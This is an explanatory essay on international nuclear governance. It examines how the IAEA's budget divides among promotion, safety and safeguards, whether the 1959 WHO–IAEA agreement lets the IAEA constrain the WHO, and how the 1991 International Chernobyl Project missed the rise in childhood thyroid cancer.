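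If a body such as UNSCEAR analyses the evidence itself and reaches the same finding as the IAEA, the IAEA's role in promoting nuclear energy probably doesn't explain that finding. Agreement is weaker evidence when both relied on the same dose estimates or the same scientists, and it can't rule out an error shared by the whole field. If the two bodies disagree, that doesn't show which one is wrong.

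The AEC's record shows why each finding needs to be checked separately. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two scientists at a laboratory the AEC funded, calculated that if every American received the permitted population dose, there would be 17,000 extra cancers a year. Their arithmetic was reasonable, since 1.7 mSv a year for about 200 million people is 340,000 person-sieverts, or 17,000 deaths at 5 per cent per sievert. But the AEC replied that the whole country could not receive the dose it allowed at a plant's boundary, and most radiation specialists agreed that the real risk was far smaller. Outside opinion thus supported the AEC on routine releases at about the time it was hiding the results of its cooling tests.

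## Who pays for promotion, safety and safeguards, and who decides?

In 1969 the US Atomic Energy Commission gave its regulators less than 4 per cent of the money it spent on developing and regulating civilian reactors. By contrast, safeguards are the IAEA's largest programme, and for 2026 the agency plans to spend more on safety and nuclear security than on nuclear power. But more than two-thirds of the planned safety and security money depends on voluntary payments, and no treaty guarantees the rest.

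### Three streams of money

The regular budget pays for the Agency's permanent staff and core work. Every member state must pay assessed contributions to it, on a scale that the General Conference sets. The United States pays by far the most. In 2017, Exchange Monitor's trade newsletter *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 21 No. 16* put its share at roughly 25 per cent. The regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, and about three-quarters of its operating part goes on staff.

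The Technical Cooperation Fund pays for assistance that member states request. Contributions are voluntary, although the Agency sets a target each year (€98 million for 2027). Hibbs explains that the Agency set up its own fund because members feared the UN's development programme would send most of the money to the more developed and powerful states. Most of the Agency's assistance nevertheless goes to countries that are already moderately developed, and the poorest members still complain about this.

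Extrabudgetary contributions are additional gifts, mostly from governments, which usually specify what the money is for. Nuclear security relies on them most heavily. The Agency plans €50.3 million of nuclear security work in 2026 and needs donors to fund €43.0 million, or 85 per cent, of it.

The figures below, in millions of euros for 2026, come from the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025).

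| Major programme | Regular budget | Needs donors | Technical cooperation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nuclear power, fuel cycle and nuclear science | 47.7 | 24.2 | 19.3 | 91.3 |
| 2. Nuclear techniques for development and the environment | 49.2 | 28.6 | 75.0 | 152.8 |
| 3. Nuclear safety and security | 43.1 | 62.0 | 34.1 | 139.1 |
| 4. Nuclear verification (safeguards) | 172.4 | 51.3 | 0 | 223.7 |
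| 5. Policy, management and administration | 98.1 | 18.6 | 0.7 | 117.3 |
| 6. Management of technical cooperation | 31.7 | 3.0 | 0 | 34.6 |
| Total | 442.1 | 187.6 | 129.1 | 758.9 |

Members are obliged to pay only the amounts in the first column. The second lists work that the Agency wants to do but can't afford without donations, so the real total for the year may be well below €759 million. The third is also an estimate, made up of €92.1 million in core project funding, €35.0 million in extra donations and €2.0 million from recipient countries.

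### How much of this is promotion?

On a narrow definition, promotion is the first major programme, which covers nuclear power and its fuel cycle. It receives 11 per cent of the regular budget and 12 per cent of all planned resources. In some respects these figures overstate promotion, because the programme includes €10.0 million from the regular budget for nuclear science, along with work on radioactive waste, dismantling old plants and converting research reactors to uranium that is less useful for bombs. But the programme clearly promotes nuclear power when it helps governments that are considering it and supports their outreach to the public.

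A broad definition of promotion adds the second programme, which covers nuclear techniques in medicine, farming and environmental work, and the sixth, which covers the staff who manage technical cooperation. Under this definition, promotion receives 29 per cent of the regular budget and 37 per cent of all planned resources. Counting every technical cooperation project as promotion would raise its share of all planned resources to 41 per cent, but would also include €34.1 million of safety projects.

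A critic can therefore use the same budget as a defender and arrive at a figure for promotional spending about three times as high. The narrow figure is the better guide to whether the Agency might play down a reactor accident, because helping a hospital buy a radiotherapy machine gives nobody much reason to do so. The wider programmes still have some relevance, since an agency that wants people to accept food irradiation, for example, has some interest in the public being relaxed about radiation.

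Excluding shared overheads, the Agency plans to spend €67.0 million from all sources on nuclear power, the fuel cycle, waste and energy training, and €80.9 million on its four safety programmes. These cover emergencies, nuclear installations, radiation and transport, and waste and the environment. In the regular budget alone, the nuclear power group gets more than safety, €33.3 million against €30.4 million. Neither split resembles the AEC's in 1969. Spending is a crude measure of promotion, however, because a speech by the Director General in favour of nuclear power costs almost nothing and may reach more people than a training course.

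### Safeguards in exchange for assistance

The balance between these programmes goes back to the founding bargain between states with advanced nuclear industries, which mainly wanted inspections, and other states, which mainly wanted help. After the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, the Agency had far more material to inspect, and the cost of safeguards began to rise.

According to Hibbs, the two groups agreed to link growth in the safeguards budget to growth in the Technical Cooperation Fund, and some participants thought the compromise cynical. He reports that the yearly safeguards budget rose from $1.2 million in 1970 to about $100 million in 1994, while the fund rose from about $5 million to about $50 million.

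These figures show that the link was loose. The developing countries secured a growing programme, but it grew more slowly than safeguards spending. From 1970 to 1994, safeguards spending grew more than eightyfold, or about 20 per cent a year, while the fund grew tenfold, or about 10 per cent a year. The fund went from four times the size of the safeguards budget to half its size. American consumer prices nearly quadrupled over the period, so the fund's real value rose less than threefold.

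The gap has probably widened again since 2017, when Hibbs put safeguards at €135 million and the fund at €90 million. Safeguards have since risen by more than a quarter, and the fund's target by about 9 per cent. Accounting may explain part of that difference, because the 2026 safeguards figure includes €13.5 million for shared services such as administration, and the older figure may not.

The fact that both budgets grew for 24 years doesn't prove that anyone linked them. The developing countries' demands are better evidence. In a February 2026 statement to the Agency's budget committee, the G-77 (2026), a bloc of developing countries that negotiates with China, asked for the fund's target to move "in tandem" with the operating part of the regular budget. It also asked the Agency to spend any savings from staff costs on technical cooperation.

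### How governments settle the budget

The Director General's staff draft a budget, a committee of the Board of Governors discusses it, and the Board recommends a figure to the General Conference. Under the Statute, both bodies need a two-thirds majority to approve it. If all 35 Board members vote, twelve can block it. In practice governments seek consensus, which gives objectors even more weight. The United States has one vote but can also threaten not to pay.

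The G-77 describes the Agency as having three equally important pillars: promotion (including technical cooperation), safety and safeguards. It does not ask for the budget to be split equally among them, and its specific requests in February were about promotion, not safety. Safety would gain most from an equal split. The 2026 regular budget has €344.0 million left after €98.1 million for central administration, so each pillar would get about €115 million, more than two and a half times what safety and security now receive combined.

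The European Union stresses the Agency's legal duty to inspect. In May 2026 the EU (2026) told the budget committee that the Agency must have enough money to meet its safeguards obligations, which would probably require an increase. It also supported technical cooperation and complained that nuclear security was still "overly reliant" on extrabudgetary money.

Iran has made the developing countries' complaint more bluntly, though it has its own reasons to resent the inspectors, who once found it in breach of its safeguards obligations. In July 2026, Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) accused the Agency of a "hyperfocus on safeguards" and said safeguards took most of the regular budget. They take 39 per cent, or almost exactly half if central administration is left out. Iran is right that technical cooperation depends on voluntary money, but that has been true for decades.

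### Where this leaves safety

Safeguards agreements oblige the Agency to carry out inspections, so governments that cut safeguards funding must explain how the Agency is to meet its obligations. Assistance has the support of the many members that receive it. Safety work has less protection from either treaty obligations or members' support. Hibbs argues that the Agency's other work, without such treaty obligations, depends more on political bargaining and on events such as major accidents. The Board relied on voluntary contributions for extra safety work after Three Mile Island, which fits his account.

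Safeguards and promotion do not appear to have taken money from safety, however. Arms Control Today put the Agency's 2007 budget at just under $145 million for verification and about $30 million for safety and security, or about a fifth as much. In the 2026 regular budget, safety and security receive a quarter as much as verification, a modest relative increase for a period that included the Fukushima accident.

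Of the €80.9 million planned for the four safety programmes in 2026, the regular budget provides 38 per cent and the Agency is looking to donors for another 20 per cent. The remaining 42 per cent comes through technical cooperation, which the G-77 counts as promotion. Some of the Agency's safety work, such as helping a country set up a radiation regulator, therefore depends on the same fund as its work on crops and cancer. Abolishing the promotional budget would also remove a large part of the safety budget unless governments agreed to replace the money.

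Relying on technical cooperation also gives recipient governments a large say in which safety projects happen, since they make the requests. This works well when a government knows it needs help, but less well when it has neglected safety and would rather not draw attention to it.

Donors also have influence because they choose which projects to fund. The Agency partly shields its inspections from this influence. It does not use extrabudgetary money for safeguards inspectors' salaries, according to the trade newsletter WTTL's account of a US Government Accountability Office report. This keeps inspectors' pay from depending on a government that might care about the result, but it also means donors can't easily fill the gap when the regular budget is tight.

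Nuclear security has no such protection, and its dependence on donors is partly a political choice. According to Hibbs, many developing countries resisted expanding the Agency's role in it, so the governments that wanted the work have largely had to pay for it themselves. In 2017 a group of US congressmen backed a resolution supporting the Agency's nuclear security work. One of them told Exchange Monitor that they did so because they thought it "a more likely target" for cuts than the Agency's other work.

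The Agency now also hopes to attract private finance and "non-traditional donors". The G-77 supports this, provided fundraising for other projects doesn't draw money away from technical cooperation. If the new donors included companies that build or sell reactors, their funding would carry a commercial interest that assessed contributions do not.

### Frozen budgets

Arms Control Today traces budget restraint to the mid-1980s, when a group of wealthy countries imposed "zero real growth", meaning the budget could rise only with inflation. Hibbs dates the start of zero-growth budgets to 1994. Modest increases began in 2003, but the 2025 budget was again set at zero real growth, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Budget Update for 2025*.

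For 2026 and 2027 governments went further and chose zero nominal growth, which keeps the budget at the same number of euros regardless of inflation. The Agency's formula would have raised the budget by 3.8 per cent a year, adding €16.8 million in 2026 and €34.2 million in 2027, a total of €51.0 million. Only part of that total reflects purchasing power lost to new inflation, because the formula combined expected inflation of about 2 per cent with a correction factor of 1.8 per cent.

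The freeze barely changed the balance between programmes in the regular budget. Every major programme, including those for promotion and safety, received the same operating budget for 2026 as in 2025, to the nearest euro, except administration, which gained €279,168 from the capital budget. Both the EU and the G-77 (2026) criticised the freeze in May 2026. The EU accepted it for 2027 for the sake of consensus, but warned that repeated freezes meant real cuts.

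Frozen budgets also give some reason to doubt that the Agency promotes reactors in order to grow, since the industry's expansion has so far brought it more work on the same regular budget. Its leaders do have a reason to point to that expansion when they ask for money. In his foreword to the 2026–2027 budget, Grossi argues that plans to triple the world's nuclear capacity will increase the demand for safeguards, and that the Agency will need to consider how to pay for meeting it.

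### Late payments and American money

The more immediate problem is that members pay late. In November 2025 Grossi told the Board that the Agency was seriously short of cash, according to the EU (2025), whose members had all paid. By May 2026 governments owed €124.2 million in regular contributions. The EU (2026) put this at nearly a third of the 2025 assessment and called the increase unprecedented. A warning followed in June that the Agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of its members, including some of the largest contributors, had not yet paid for the year, according to the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The Agency stayed open, and its General Conference still met in September.

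A reserve called the Working Capital Fund is meant to cover such gaps. The Agency's staff have proposed raising it to about €37 million, enough to cover one month of the regular budget. The debts outstanding in May were more than three times that amount.

American policy has been uncertain since 2017, when the first Trump administration considered deeply cutting or even ending US funding for UN agencies and related bodies. Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's Director General, was asking for a 2.1 per cent increase. He warned that without it the Agency could not carry out its monitoring in Iran, the Southeast Missourian reported. His choice of example shows that he expected the Agency's monitoring work to persuade Washington.

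In 2025 the US government planned cuts in its payments to some international organisations, but not to the IAEA. The State Department's *Congressional Notification Transmittal Letter* (2025), sent to Congress in September, reports that the government had paid the Agency $83.4 million and planned to pay the remaining $33.3 million in full. It planned to pay none of the $269.6 million it still owed to the UN's regular budget and only 66 per cent of what it owed to the Food and Agriculture Organization. It planned to pay in full what it still owed to most of the other organisations listed, including the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which also does verification work.

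Those plans were no guarantee for the following year. *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) described reported US limits on funding for two leading nonproliferation agencies, probably the IAEA and the OPCW. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid, and might have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria.

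Late payments do not seem to have stopped much of the IAEA's planned work in 2025, when it used 99.8 per cent of its regular budget. In a longer cash shortage, the Agency would have the strongest reason to keep funding inspections, because it has a legal duty to carry them out. Reactor safety reviews would be easier to postpone, since governments request them and no treaty requires them.

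## Does the 1959 agreement let the IAEA silence the World Health Organization?

The 1959 agreement gives the IAEA no power to stop the WHO from studying radiation or publishing what it finds. It does require the WHO to consult the IAEA first, and campaigners argue that this prevents the WHO from acting as a check on what the IAEA tells the public about radiation. The WHO could fill that role because it doesn't promote nuclear energy, but it has often left the subject to the IAEA, and by 2011 it reportedly had very few radiation specialists of its own.

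### The disputed clauses

The full text is in the WHO's *Agreements with Other Intergovernmental Organizations*. In Article I.2, the WHO recognises that the IAEA has "the primary responsibility" for research on peaceful atomic energy and its development and use. This is "without prejudice" to the WHO's right to do international health work, "including research, in all its aspects", so the WHO can still study cancer near a damaged reactor, for example. The article is lopsided, though, because the IAEA does not acknowledge in return that the WHO has primary responsibility for health.

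Article I.3 matters most to the critics. It requires an organisation planning a programme in which the other "has or may have a substantial interest" to consult the other "with a view to adjusting the matter by mutual agreement". NIRS, an American anti-nuclear group, read this in 2000 as requiring the IAEA's agreement to any WHO programme on the health effects of nuclear energy (*Conflicting Mandates, Co-Opted Studies*). But the article only requires the organisations to seek agreement. It doesn't forbid either one to go ahead if the talks fail, and it provides for no arbitrator or waiting period. It also binds both sides equally, so any IAEA veto over the WHO's cancer studies would imply a WHO veto over the IAEA's.

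A duty to consult can still do harm, because it gives the Agency early notice of a study it may dislike and a chance to object before the work begins. A WHO manager who wants to avoid a quarrel may then narrow the study or drop it.

Article III.1 lets each organisation withhold information if, in its own judgement, sharing it would break a confidence or "otherwise interfere with the orderly conduct of its operations". That last phrase could cover almost anything embarrassing. But the clause is about what the two organisations must give each other, so the IAEA could use it to keep its own data from the WHO, but not to stop the WHO from publishing data it had collected.

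Under Article XII, either side can ask for a revision. If they cannot agree on one, either can end the agreement on 31 December of any year by giving notice by 30 June of that year. The WHO has never given notice.

### Is the agreement unusual?

The WHO has similar agreements with other UN bodies, including the International Labour Organization (ILO), the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education and science.

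| Partner | When the two must consult | Exchange of information | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILO (1948) | Regularly, on common interests | The fullest possible, with protection for confidential material | By notice, if they can't agree on a revision |
| FAO (1948) | Regularly, on common interests | As for the ILO | No clause on ending it |
| UNESCO (1948) | Regularly, and when in doubt about who is responsible for a planned activity | As for the ILO | By notice, if they can't agree on a revision |
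| IAEA (1959) | Regularly, and before any programme that may substantially interest the other | Each reports its plans, but may withhold what it judges would break a confidence or disrupt its work | By notice, if they can't agree on a revision |
| UN Industrial Development Organization (1989) | Regularly, on common interests | As for the ILO | By notice |

Much of the disputed wording is standard. The WHO's agreement with UNESCO also contains "primary responsibility", "without prejudice" and "mutual agreement", but under that agreement the WHO has primary responsibility for research in health and medicine.

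The IAEA agreement's duty to consult does cover many more activities than the UNESCO agreement's, which applies only in case of doubt. Its right to withhold information is also much broader, and it lacks the usual promise of the "fullest and promptest" exchange. The reason may be innocent, since governments were going to give the Agency sensitive information about their nuclear sites. But to check the Agency's work, the WHO would need the Agency's data, and this agreement gives it a weaker claim to that data than it has to the ILO's.

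### The contest of the 1950s

The WHO once hoped to lead on radiation. Richards (2022) recounts in *1945–1964 WHO's Right to Health?* that in 1950 an international congress of radiologists asked the WHO to take up radiation protection. In 1953 Austria asked it to set worldwide exposure limits for workers and the public, and in January 1954 a WHO report favoured rules that would bind every member state. Two members of the WHO's Executive Board, one of them American, strongly opposed this as overreach. The WHO's constitution allows it to issue regulations in only five fields, and radiation isn't one of them. Marcolino Candau, the Brazilian who led the WHO from 1953 to 1973, replied that it could still draft a convention on any matter within its competence.

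The United States preferred that the IAEA set global radiation safety standards, and in 1958 John McCone, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), asked the Agency's General Conference to have it do so. Richards places the agreement amid disputes between the two organisations in the spring of 1959, but those disputes can't explain its wording, because the same clauses appear in the IAEA's *Relations with Specialized Agencies* (1958) and the Agency's Board had approved them on 18 September 1958.

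Richards also writes that the WHO had to comply as a subordinate agency, but nothing in the agreement makes it one, and Candau didn't act like a subordinate. In 1963 and 1964 he objected to an IAEA plan to convene a panel on the emergency doses the public might accept after a reactor accident. He told Sigvard Eklund, the Agency's Director General, that it was "particularly inappropriate" for an atomic energy agency to make basic recommendations of that kind. He also accused the Agency of intruding on countries' health programmes without assessing what they needed.

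The Agency's staff answered that the WHO lacked the capability to do the work, though they admitted that its co-sponsorship gave their regulations legitimacy. They also feared that competition from the WHO could cost them almost $1.4 million, or 60 per cent of what they expected from a UN technical assistance programme in 1964. Each side complained that the other was planning meetings without consulting it, so Article I.3 was not giving either much control.

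American influence on the WHO's radiation work came largely through experts. The WHO ran its first international course in radiation protection, held in Stockholm in 1955, jointly with the AEC. Scientists with AEC connections later led WHO study groups, and one of them directed the WHO's work on radiation genetics from 1958 to 1967. Some of this influence began before the 1959 agreement and would probably have continued without it.

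Not all the cooperation that followed threatened the WHO's independence. Rentetzi describes a joint service that, by 1967, was using dosimeters sent by post to check the radiation doses delivered by hospitals' machines. The two organisations still run a network of about 80 laboratories that calibrate dosimetry equipment.

### The campaign and the missing proceedings

Few people outside the two organisations paid attention to the agreement until after Chernobyl. On 27 April 2007 a coalition called IndependentWHO began a vigil outside the WHO's headquarters in Geneva, with one to three people standing there from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. every working day (IPS's *Fukushima, Chernobyl Raise Questions about WHO’s Role* (2011)). That November, doctors and other health workers called for a revision of the agreement in Independence for WHO's *Appeal by Health Professionals for the Independence of W.H.O*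 (2007).

Oliver Tickell argued in The Guardian in May 2009, on the agreement's fiftieth anniversary, that although its language appears even-handed, in practice it had given the IAEA "an effective veto" over WHO work related to nuclear power.

Other critics have read provisions into the agreement that it doesn't contain. No clause makes the IAEA responsible for the victims of a nuclear accident, although the Swiss academic Jean Ziegler told IPS that, in line with the agreement, the WHO regarded the IAEA as solely responsible for them. The IAEA's reports to the Security Council also give it no authority over a health agency, although campaigners cite them to argue that it outranks the WHO.

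Tickell's most concrete evidence is that the full proceedings of two conferences on the health effects of Chernobyl, in Geneva in 1995 and in Kyiv in 2001, had not been published. Zumach (2011), in *Radioaktive Strahlung immer gefährlich*, an article for the German newspaper *taz*, reported that only twelve of the more than 700 documents from the Geneva conference had been published. He also reported that Hiroshi Nakajima, who led the WHO at the time, had since confirmed in a television interview that the IAEA insisted on this and cited the agreement.

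Nakajima was in a position to know, so this is the most direct evidence that the IAEA used the agreement to keep research from the public. But it is second-hand, and Zumach doesn't say which clause the IAEA relied on. If the account is right, the WHO's leaders gave in to a demand that the agreement did not entitle the IAEA to make.

Baverstock and Williams (2006), in *The Chernobyl Accident 20 Years On*, suggest a more mundane explanation. They confirm that the 1995 proceedings never came out in an accessible form, but describe a poorly prepared WHO conference that attracted "a significant number of dubious reports". They had no reason to protect either organisation. Keith Baverstock had advised the WHO's European office on radiation until 2003, when, according to Tickell, the office sacked him after he warned that official models understated the risks. The critics also disagree about who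 held the conference and where. In 2000, NIRS complained about the unpublished report of a 1995 conference that it said the IAEA had held in Vienna.

### Deference without a veto

Baverstock and Williams make a more plausible charge than Tickell's. They write that the WHO "seems to accept" that the IAEA has the dominant role in investigating the health effects of nuclear accidents. The WHO played only a minor part in the IAEA's 1991 study of Chernobyl, for example, and in 2005 it issued the reassuring press release for a forum that the IAEA had initiated. Baverstock and Williams recommend reassessing the arrangement to avoid conflicts of interest and want the UN to commission an independent review.

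They blame the WHO for much of its own weakness. Its headquarters and its European office ran separate Chernobyl programmes with little coordination. Headquarters had $20 million, mostly from Japan, and appears to have spent much of it on unproductive pilot projects and on training and equipment. The largest share went to Russia, the least exposed of the three affected countries. For five years from 1992, the European Commission "very strongly discouraged" joint studies with the WHO. None of these problems required interference from the IAEA.

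WHO staff could also publish unwelcome findings. Baverstock was working for WHO's European office in 1992 when he co-wrote a letter to *Nature* about thyroid cancer after Chernobyl. According to his later article with Williams, senior IAEA officials were hostile at the time to reports that radiation had caused an increase in the disease.

The WHO has always denied that it takes orders from the Agency. In a February 2001 statement, quoted in a critical Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung article, it denied that the agreement implied "a submission of one organization to the authority of the other". Margaret Chan, then the WHO's Director-General, met the campaigners on 4 May 2011, eight weeks after the Fukushima accident began. Afterwards the WHO repeated that the agreement did not stop it from acting independently, and Chan promised to look into why the 2001 proceedings had not been published (The Independent's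 *UN health agency upholds research on nuclear radiation*).

IndependentWHO wanted the WHO to have full responsibility for coordinating work on radiation and health. It had sent its main proposal to diplomatic missions in Geneva. *Nuclear Threat Draws WHO and Civil Society Closer* (Capdevila, 2011) reports that no government would put the proposal to the World Health Assembly, although Cuba offered to second it. The WHO's member states can ask for a revision of the agreement at any time, so it has lasted more because of their lack of interest than because of its terms.

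Chan said at the meeting that no low dose of radiation is harmless. The IAEA's own safety standards already included the same assumption, so the remark was less of a break with the agency than *Taz* suggested.

According to Zumach, Chan admitted that the WHO had almost no radiation expertise of its own left. It had closed the radiation department at its headquarters two years earlier under pressure from private and government donors, and only one radiation biologist remained. Wladimir Tchertkoff, who had made documentaries about Chernobyl, told IPS that the WHO had five people working on the subject, only two of them graduates. Neither figure is an official headcount, and both come from articles sympathetic to the campaign, but Chan had little reason to exaggerate the WHO's weakness.

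Zumach adds that the department's deputy head tried to lower the WHO's limits for exposure to radioactive iodine and failed because the IAEA and France objected. He gives no date or document. If this happened, the Agency pressed the WHO on a health question with the help of a government that depends heavily on nuclear power.

### The WHO's radiation work since 2011

The Fukushima accident tested whether the WHO could still reach its own judgement. The WHO's slides *Public Health Response to Fukushima* list assessing health risks among its tasks and the IAEA among several partners. On 23 May 2012 the WHO published a preliminary estimate of the doses people received in the first year. The German paediatrician Alex Rosen attacked the estimate that August in *Analysis of WHO report on Fukushima catastrophe* (Rosen, 2012).

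A fuller report on health risks, published in 2013, found a slightly higher risk of certain cancers among the most heavily exposed children, and probably no observable increase in the wider population. The campaign group Beyond Nuclear blamed the agreement for this reassuring result, but also noted that Japan's government thought the WHO had overstated the harm (Beyond Nuclear's *WHO predictably downplays Fukushima health impacts; Japanese government even more so*). The WHO had therefore published a finding that a government with a large nuclear industry disliked, which would be unlikely if the IAEA had a working veto. The Japanese government's Reconstruction Agency later cited the WHO's conclusion as reassurance in *Safety in Fukushima*, alongside a similar one from UNSCEAR.

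The WHO's handling of safety standards was less independent. In late May 2012 its Executive Board received the new edition of the International Basic Safety Standards, the main international rules on radiation protection, which the IAEA had already adopted. According to an observer's notes, the People's Health Movement's *Radiation protection and safety of radiation sources* (2012), members got the document that morning, in English only, and were asked to "note" it. Norway's delegate said it was 300 pages long. China's asked why the Board could not approve it instead, and Switzerland's pointed out that the WHO was already under criticism for its dealings with the IAEA.

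An official apologised and said the WHO's internal process had caused the delay. He added that if the Board did not note the standards, they would come out anyway under the names of six other sponsors. The Board noted them without objection. WHO technical staff had worked on the text, so the organisation had some influence, but the governments that oversee the WHO had no real chance to examine rules that would carry its name.

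In an emergency, the WHO relies heavily on outside experts. Neira, who directed its work on public health and the environment, described a network of 44 specialist centres that can help assess risks and treat victims. This is a sensible way to find doctors quickly, but it is less useful for checking the IAEA's claims over many years. That takes permanent staff who know the data and whose job is to follow the dispute.

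It is unclear how many such specialists the WHO now employs, but its finances have become less secure. In January 2026 it published a long rebuttal of the United States' reasons for leaving the organisation (UN News' *US withdrawal from WHO ‘risks global safety’, agency says in detailed rebuttal*). Cancelling the 1959 agreement would end the WHO's duty to consult the Agency but would not fund the specialists it needs to check the Agency's work.

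## Did the 1991 International Chernobyl Project understate the harm?

The project understated one harm, thyroid cancer in children, which became the accident's most prominent effect on public health. Its doctors examined far too few children to detect the disease. Local doctors had told them of cases, but the project described these reports as hearsay in its summary, though it warned that thyroid tumours might increase later. Scientists outside the IAEA also doubted the reports, so the mistake doesn't prove a cover-up, but it did make the accident look less harmful than it was.

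### What the Soviet government wanted

By 1989 the Soviet government planned to relocate people only from places where they would receive more than 350 mSv over a lifetime. The Academy of Sciences in Belarus, the worst-affected republic, objected. In October 1989 the Soviet government asked the IAEA to organise an international assessment of its policy and of how well it had protected people's health. According to the IAEA's overview, *The International Chernobyl Project* (1991), six other organisations took part, including the WHO, UNSCEAR and the European Commission.

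A committee of 21 scientists directed the project and took responsibility for its findings. Its chairman, Itsuzo Shigematsu, ran the Radiation Effects Research Foundation in Hiroshima, which studies survivors of the atomic bombs. About 200 experts from 25 countries volunteered their time, and the IAEA provided the secretariat.

The committee presented its results at a conference in Vienna in May 1991. In the proceedings, the IAEA's *The International Chernobyl Project* (1991), Hans Blix, then the Agency's Director General, explains that he wanted the scientific direction to be separate from the Agency. That gave the scientists some protection from the IAEA but less from the Soviet government, which had chosen the question and supplied much of the data. The Soviet government also wanted the project to reassure people. The head of its delegation told the conference that one goal, besides an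 impartial evaluation, was "instilling confidence in the affected populations".

### Whom the doctors examined

The project covered about 825,000 people who still lived on contaminated land. In the second half of 1990, medical teams visited seven contaminated settlements and compared their residents with people in similar but cleaner places. In each settlement, the teams aimed to examine about 20 people at each of five ages (2, 5, 10, 40 and 60). They saw 1,356 people in all, nearly 800 of them children.

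The project left out the clean-up workers, about 600,000 people, and everyone who had already moved away. Fred Mettler, who had led the project's health work, defended this choice in a 1996 article, *Health Effects*. He argued that by 1990 nobody could reduce the workers' doses, whereas people in the villages were still receiving radiation and the government had to decide whether to move them.

That reason suited a study of relocation but not a study of harm. The thyroid gland absorbs iodine, and the reactor had released huge amounts of a radioactive form, iodine-131, which children took in mainly by drinking fresh milk. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so it had almost vanished by the end of summer 1986. UNSCEAR's *Evaluation of Data on Thyroid Cancer* (2018) puts the average thyroid dose at about 900 milligrays (a measure of the energy tissue absorbs from radiation)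 for evacuated children and about 170 for children who stayed in the contaminated areas. The project therefore missed the children at greatest average risk. It also devoted a third of its work with children to two-year-olds, who were born in 1988 and had never been exposed to the iodine.

K.K. Dushutin, who ran a research centre at Chernobyl, made a similar complaint in Vienna. He said the conclusions would not calm the public because the project had studied whole villages rather than the groups at high risk.

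### What the project found

The committee concluded that people in both sets of settlements had significant health problems, but none that it could attribute directly to radiation. Between 10 and 15 per cent of adults needed medical care. The children were generally healthy, and their thyroid function was normal. Anxiety was widespread, and 72 per cent of adults in the contaminated settlements wanted to move, compared with about 8 per cent elsewhere. The project's estimates of radiation doses, excluding doses to the thyroid, were usually two to three times lower than the official Soviet ones. Soviet scientists accepted this and said they had deliberately made their estimates high.

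Thyroid doses were much less certain. André Bouville, who worked on the dose estimates, told the conference that his group lacked the raw data and could judge only whether the Soviet figures were of the right order of magnitude.

The committee was more guarded about cancer. It found no marked increase in the official data, but said the data were not detailed enough to rule out an increase in some types of tumour. It wrote that "only hearsay information" was available on leukaemia and thyroid tumours. It also wrote that "there may be a statistically detectable increase" in thyroid tumours in the future, given the thyroid doses reported for children.

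The full Technical Report was more definite. In passages that Mettler later quoted, it said that extra thyroid cancers were expected "in the decades to come", mostly in children. But the report ran to more than 500 pages, and Mettler admitted that its length, price and limited availability had put people off reading it. Most people relied on summaries. The day before the conference, *Chernobyl* (Highfield, 1991), a Daily Telegraph article headlined "the final reckoning", told readers to expect a clear picture of the health effects that week, although five years after the accident was too soon to assess its effect on most cancers.

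Janusz Nauman, a Polish delegate, suggested following the statement that no illness could be attributed to radiation with a warning that nobody should expect to see cancers or genetic effects before 1995. This would have discouraged readers from treating the result as final, although the thyroid cancers had already begun to appear.

### What a small survey could detect

Childhood thyroid cancer is normally very rare. Published estimates range from about 0.5 to 4 cases per million children a year, depending partly on the age group. If the normal rate is one per million and an accident multiplies it by a hundred, the new rate is 100 per million, or an expected 0.1 new cases a year among 1,000 children. A team that followed those children for a year would find no new cases about nine times out of ten. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, it would need to follow about 30,000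 children.

The project's sampling plan called for only about 280 children who lived in contaminated settlements and had been alive at the time of the accident (20 five-year-olds and 20 ten-year-olds in each of seven settlements). Even if cancers had accumulated unnoticed for four years, a hundredfold increase in the thyroid cancer rate would have produced only about 0.1 cases among them. That the survey found no thyroid cancer was therefore almost no evidence that the rate had stayed normal.

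Abel González of the IAEA asked in Vienna whether any study could ever have the statistical power to detect late effects of the accident. Mettler replied that thyroid cancer might be "very easy to see" in some groups of children. He was right, but finding the cancers required hospital records, which covered far more children than his teams could examine.

The Gomel region of Belarus, just north of Chernobyl, had roughly 370,000 children. At the normal rate of one case per million children a year, doctors would expect one case every two or three years. The chairman of the Belarusian government's Chernobyl committee told the conference that doctors had registered 14 in 1990 alone, or about 38 per million children. Even if better detection had increased the number of cases found tenfold, doctors would have expected only about four that year.

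### The argument in Vienna

The Belarusian chairman said that a research institute in Minsk had checked the 14 cases and that Moscow had confirmed them. The region had registered only one case up to 1985. He warned that the word "hearsay" would undermine confidence in the project, and he asked the committee to amend the text before releasing it. But the IAEA had issued the overview on 17 May, four days before the conference opened, according to its catalogue page for *The International Chernobyl Project* (1991), and the copy on its website still contains the sentence.

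N.D. Tron'ko, who directed an endocrinology institute in Kyiv, reported that surgeons had operated on 20 cases of thyroid cancer in 1990, compared with one or two a year from 1985 to 1988. He did not claim to know the cause, and he accepted that better medical care might explain the increase. But he pointed out that more than 8,000 Ukrainian children had received high thyroid doses. The disease had taken ten years to appear after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and eight in the Marshall Islands, where an American bomb test had exposed people to fallout. Tron'ko did not share the "optimistic view" that radiation-induced cases would take ten years to appear.

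Mettler then told the conference that pathologists at his institute had confirmed 20 cases since the project ended. He still doubted that anyone knew the cause, because the earlier rate was unclear and doctors might have switched from feeling children's necks to scanning them with ultrasound. He thought it might take another five or ten years to find out.

Mettler had a point about the earlier rate. A 1996 article in the IAEA's *Bulletin*, which Tron'ko co-wrote, put the Kyiv institute's count at 8 to 11 childhood cases a year in the first four years after the accident and 26 in 1990. By those figures, cases had roughly tripled, whereas Tron'ko's 1991 figures implied an increase of at least tenfold. Mettler was unsure of the cause and size of the increase, but his own pathologists had shown that the cancers were real.

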